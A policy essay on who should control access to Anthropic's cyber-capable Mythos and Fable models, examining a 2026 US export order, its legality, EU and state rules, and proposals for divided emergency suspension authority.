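At a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused. American officials were all but certain that the Chinese government had directed the approach. The Chinese embassy said it was not familiar with the request and denied that the government was connected to it. No export control covered the model at the time, so Anthropic alone made what was in effect a foreign policy decision.

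European banks were also left out in April. Several large American banks began testing Mythos after the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called financial executives to a meeting about its abilities. The French company Mistral responded to the exclusion of European banks by starting work on its own model. Excluding allies can therefore encourage more companies to build the kind of model the restriction was meant to contain.

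Anthropic's June expansion reportedly included NATO and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA. The US order came ten days later, before ENISA could use its invitation. When Mythos 5 returned, the US government approved only American organisations. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions would get the model, but it was unclear which ones.

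OpenAI gave governments access to its models by a different route. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes an April demonstration for about 50 federal cyber defenders and reports that government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. By June, OpenAI had partnerships with seven countries, including France, Germany and Japan, and with EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). These partnerships give allies a second supplier, but OpenAI is also American and subject to the same export rules.

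Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. Christakis (2026), a law professor in Grenoble, replies in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. Americans lost the models too, which supports him on intent. But a European hospital that loses its security tools is equally exposed whatever the reason, so the lawmakers have grounds to worry about dependence even if Washington meant no harm.

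### Washington's part in choosing users

The export order ended on 30 June, but the government kept some influence over who could use Mythos. That day, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to Glasswing's other American and international members.

The government's clearest remaining role is reviewing applications for Specialized Access, the tier for testing critical systems. Anthropic does not name the agencies involved or say whether the government can veto an applicant.

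An American power company benefits from this arrangement because officials may know of threats that Anthropic doesn't. A French power company would have to accept that a foreign government might learn which parts of the grid the company wants to attack in a test, so it might reasonably prefer a weaker model.

The US government also gets access to some models before release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary scheme, under which developers can offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. When the Fable dispute ended, Anthropic promised to give designated agencies early access to such models and their safeguards, and to have its own engineers help with the tests. It also promised to tell the government about serious bypasses of those safeguards and to provide computing power for government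 research.

Early review might not have prevented the June order. The US and Britain had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, according to the think tank CEPA. A review helps a developer plan only if the government will stand by the result unless new evidence appears.

### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It can privately tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a licence, and it doesn't have to consult the public first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

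Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

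The order is lawful only if three conditions hold, and each is open to doubt. The model must be something the department controls, letting a foreigner use it must count as an export, and the grounds cited must be broad enough to cover every foreigner in the world.

A model's weights fit the first condition best because they resemble other technical information the law already covers. But Lutnick named the models rather than their weights, and ordinary users never receive the weights.

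The second condition is the hardest to meet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that sharing technology with a foreigner inside the US counts as an export only if the company "releases" it. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

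The essay concludes that the chance of someone laboriously copying a model through distillation shouldn't make use of the model an export, though the government could argue that it makes access amount to a release. The rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the US a finished program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

Rozenshtein also suggests that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contained the information needed to build a cyber weapon. This argument is more promising because the user does receive the answer. However, it would support a ban on dangerous answers, not on helping a foreign student with an essay. To justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

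One of the two grounds, the regulation on military intelligence, clearly does not meet the third condition. That regulation applies only to particular countries, whereas the order treated foreigners alike regardless of their country or occupation. The ground based on emerging technologies has no such limit, so the order probably depends on it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The government lifted the order a week later, which removed the company's immediate problem. The order shows that the government can use export control to close a model quickly, but not that a court would uphold doing so.

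### What other laws and agreements cover

Export controls and the European Union's AI Act both apply directly to decisions about access. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test such a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. The fine for refusing can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission can't require an American company to give a European bank access to its model.

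American state laws mostly require developers to produce documents. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. It doesn't let officials choose who uses a model, but a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. A promise to restrict dangerous models therefore becomes partly enforceable once the developer writes it into the framework, though a developer can avoid the risk of a fine by promising less.

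In September, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed an accord with the White House that nobody can enforce in court. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

| Law or agreement | Can it close access? | Can it force a developer to grant access? | What else it asks for |
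|---|---|---|---|
| US export control | Yes, for foreigners, if courts accept that use is an export | No | Licence applications |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Only by agreement, for government testing before release | Cooperation on security |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | Only for the Commission's own tests | Risk assessments and reports of serious incidents |
| California's frontier model law | No | No | A published framework and incident reports |
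| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Similar documents and reports |
| White House accord | No | No | Internal controls and an outside auditor |

Both the Commission and the Commerce Department can close access. The Commission must follow a statutory procedure, and its decisions apply to all developers that sell in the EU, while the Commerce Department sent a private letter to one company.

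### Who ought to decide

Whoever decides should understand both the model and the attackers, act in time, answer for mistakes and gain nothing improper from the result. They should also consider people in other countries, since attacks and fixes both cross borders. No single candidate for this role meets all these conditions.

Developers know most about what their models can do. On the evening of the June order, for example, Anthropic could already say that other public models found the same flaws. Governments know more about attackers, because they have intelligence services and can compare reports from several companies. In June each side lacked part of what the other knew, and according to Anthropic, the government shared its evidence only verbally. An independent body would start with neither kind of knowledge. Without legal rights to test models and see secret evidence, it would depend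 on what developers and governments chose to share.

The need for speed is a reason to let developers and national governments decide. Anthropic switched off its models within hours of receiving the letter, and an international body would probably have taken longer to act. But whoever decides also has to restore access quickly when the reason for closing it disappears. The government shut off access to Fable in an evening but took more than two weeks to allow it again, even though Anthropic's engineers met Commerce Department officials within three days.

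Governments have a better claim to accountability than developers, even after the events of June. Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "least answerable" instrument available to the administration, and a private letter that gives no reasons deserves that criticism. But Legion LegalTech could challenge the letter in court within 11 days, while a penetration tester whom OpenAI refuses can't even learn why. Voters can also replace a government, whereas a developer answers mainly to its investors and customers.

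Every candidate except a well-designed independent body has a conflict of interest. A developer can profit from either opening or restricting a model. The US government was using Mythos while deciding who else could have it, and it was in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control rival models with similar security abilities. A rule that applied to every developer would have removed much of the suspicion that officials acted out of hostility, though these facts don't prove that they did. Amazon also had mixed interests, since it builds its own models and is a large investor in Anthropic. An independent body could avoid these conflicts only if neither the companies nor any single government funded it or chose its staff.

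An international body would be fairest to countries other than the United States. The US government is responsible to Americans, and in June it put citizens of allied and hostile states in the same category. Anthropic sells worldwide, but it gave American banks access before European ones. Membership of an international body would be hard to settle, because Western governments would not trust it with details of unfixed flaws if China and Russia had a vote. Without those two countries it would be an alliance, but it might still be much fairer to Europe than the present arrangement.

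On the day the June order ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the strongest models to nuclear weapons. The comparison suggests an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, but models would be harder to track. The agency's inspectors can measure uranium, and a country needs large, specialised plants to enrich it, whereas a model's weights fit on ordinary storage devices and nobody can count the copies. An international body could more easily run shared tests and hear complaints about exclusion than control every model.

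### Dividing the decision

These considerations favour dividing the power to decide. Developers can handle ordinary applications under published rules, because no government office could review hundreds of thousands of them quickly. A national authority should be able to suspend a model in an emergency. Independent testers should examine the authority's evidence, and a court should be able to overturn the suspension.

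Several people with different interests have proposed parts of this. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the June order, Amodei called for mandatory tests by a qualified third party and for government power to block unsafe models, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein argues that Congress has to set the standards and the procedure. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, criticised the government's "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop. Anthropic would benefit from predictable rules that also bind its competitors, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

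In April, OpenAI published its own cybersecurity plan, whose five aims include wide access for defenders and coordination between government and industry. In Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), the company repeats its objection to small approved groups. That objection is about how many people should qualify, and it leaves open who should decide when OpenAI and a government disagree about a particular person.

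An emergency power would need a standard of evidence. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which scores a bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first two, based on Anthropic's evidence. The points are sensible, but companies that sell models shouldn't make the final decision on when a government may withdraw them. CAISI and AISI could set the scores that justify a suspension, since they test models but don't sell them.

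A suspension should also expire unless the government renews it with reasons. If the June order had expired after seven days, officials would have had until 19 June to justify keeping Fable off by showing that it gave attackers something that GPT-5.5 did not. If they had failed, the public would have had the model back 12 days sooner.

Legislation is slow, and a law that named particular tests would soon be out of date, as OpenAI found with thresholds written in 2023. Congress could avoid this by writing only the procedure and the right of appeal into law and leaving the technical levels to the testing institutes. Until Congress acts, the Commerce Department could publish a control with technical limits that apply to every developer, as Mayer Brown suggests. That would be better than private letters, but it would not settle whether using a model counts as an export.

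Even a fair American authority can't switch off a model beyond its reach. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that US export controls can't stop the spread of advanced AI, but that the US can regulate it at home without stifling competition. The June case supports the first claim, because anyone could still ask Kimi K2.7 to find the same flaws while Fable was off.
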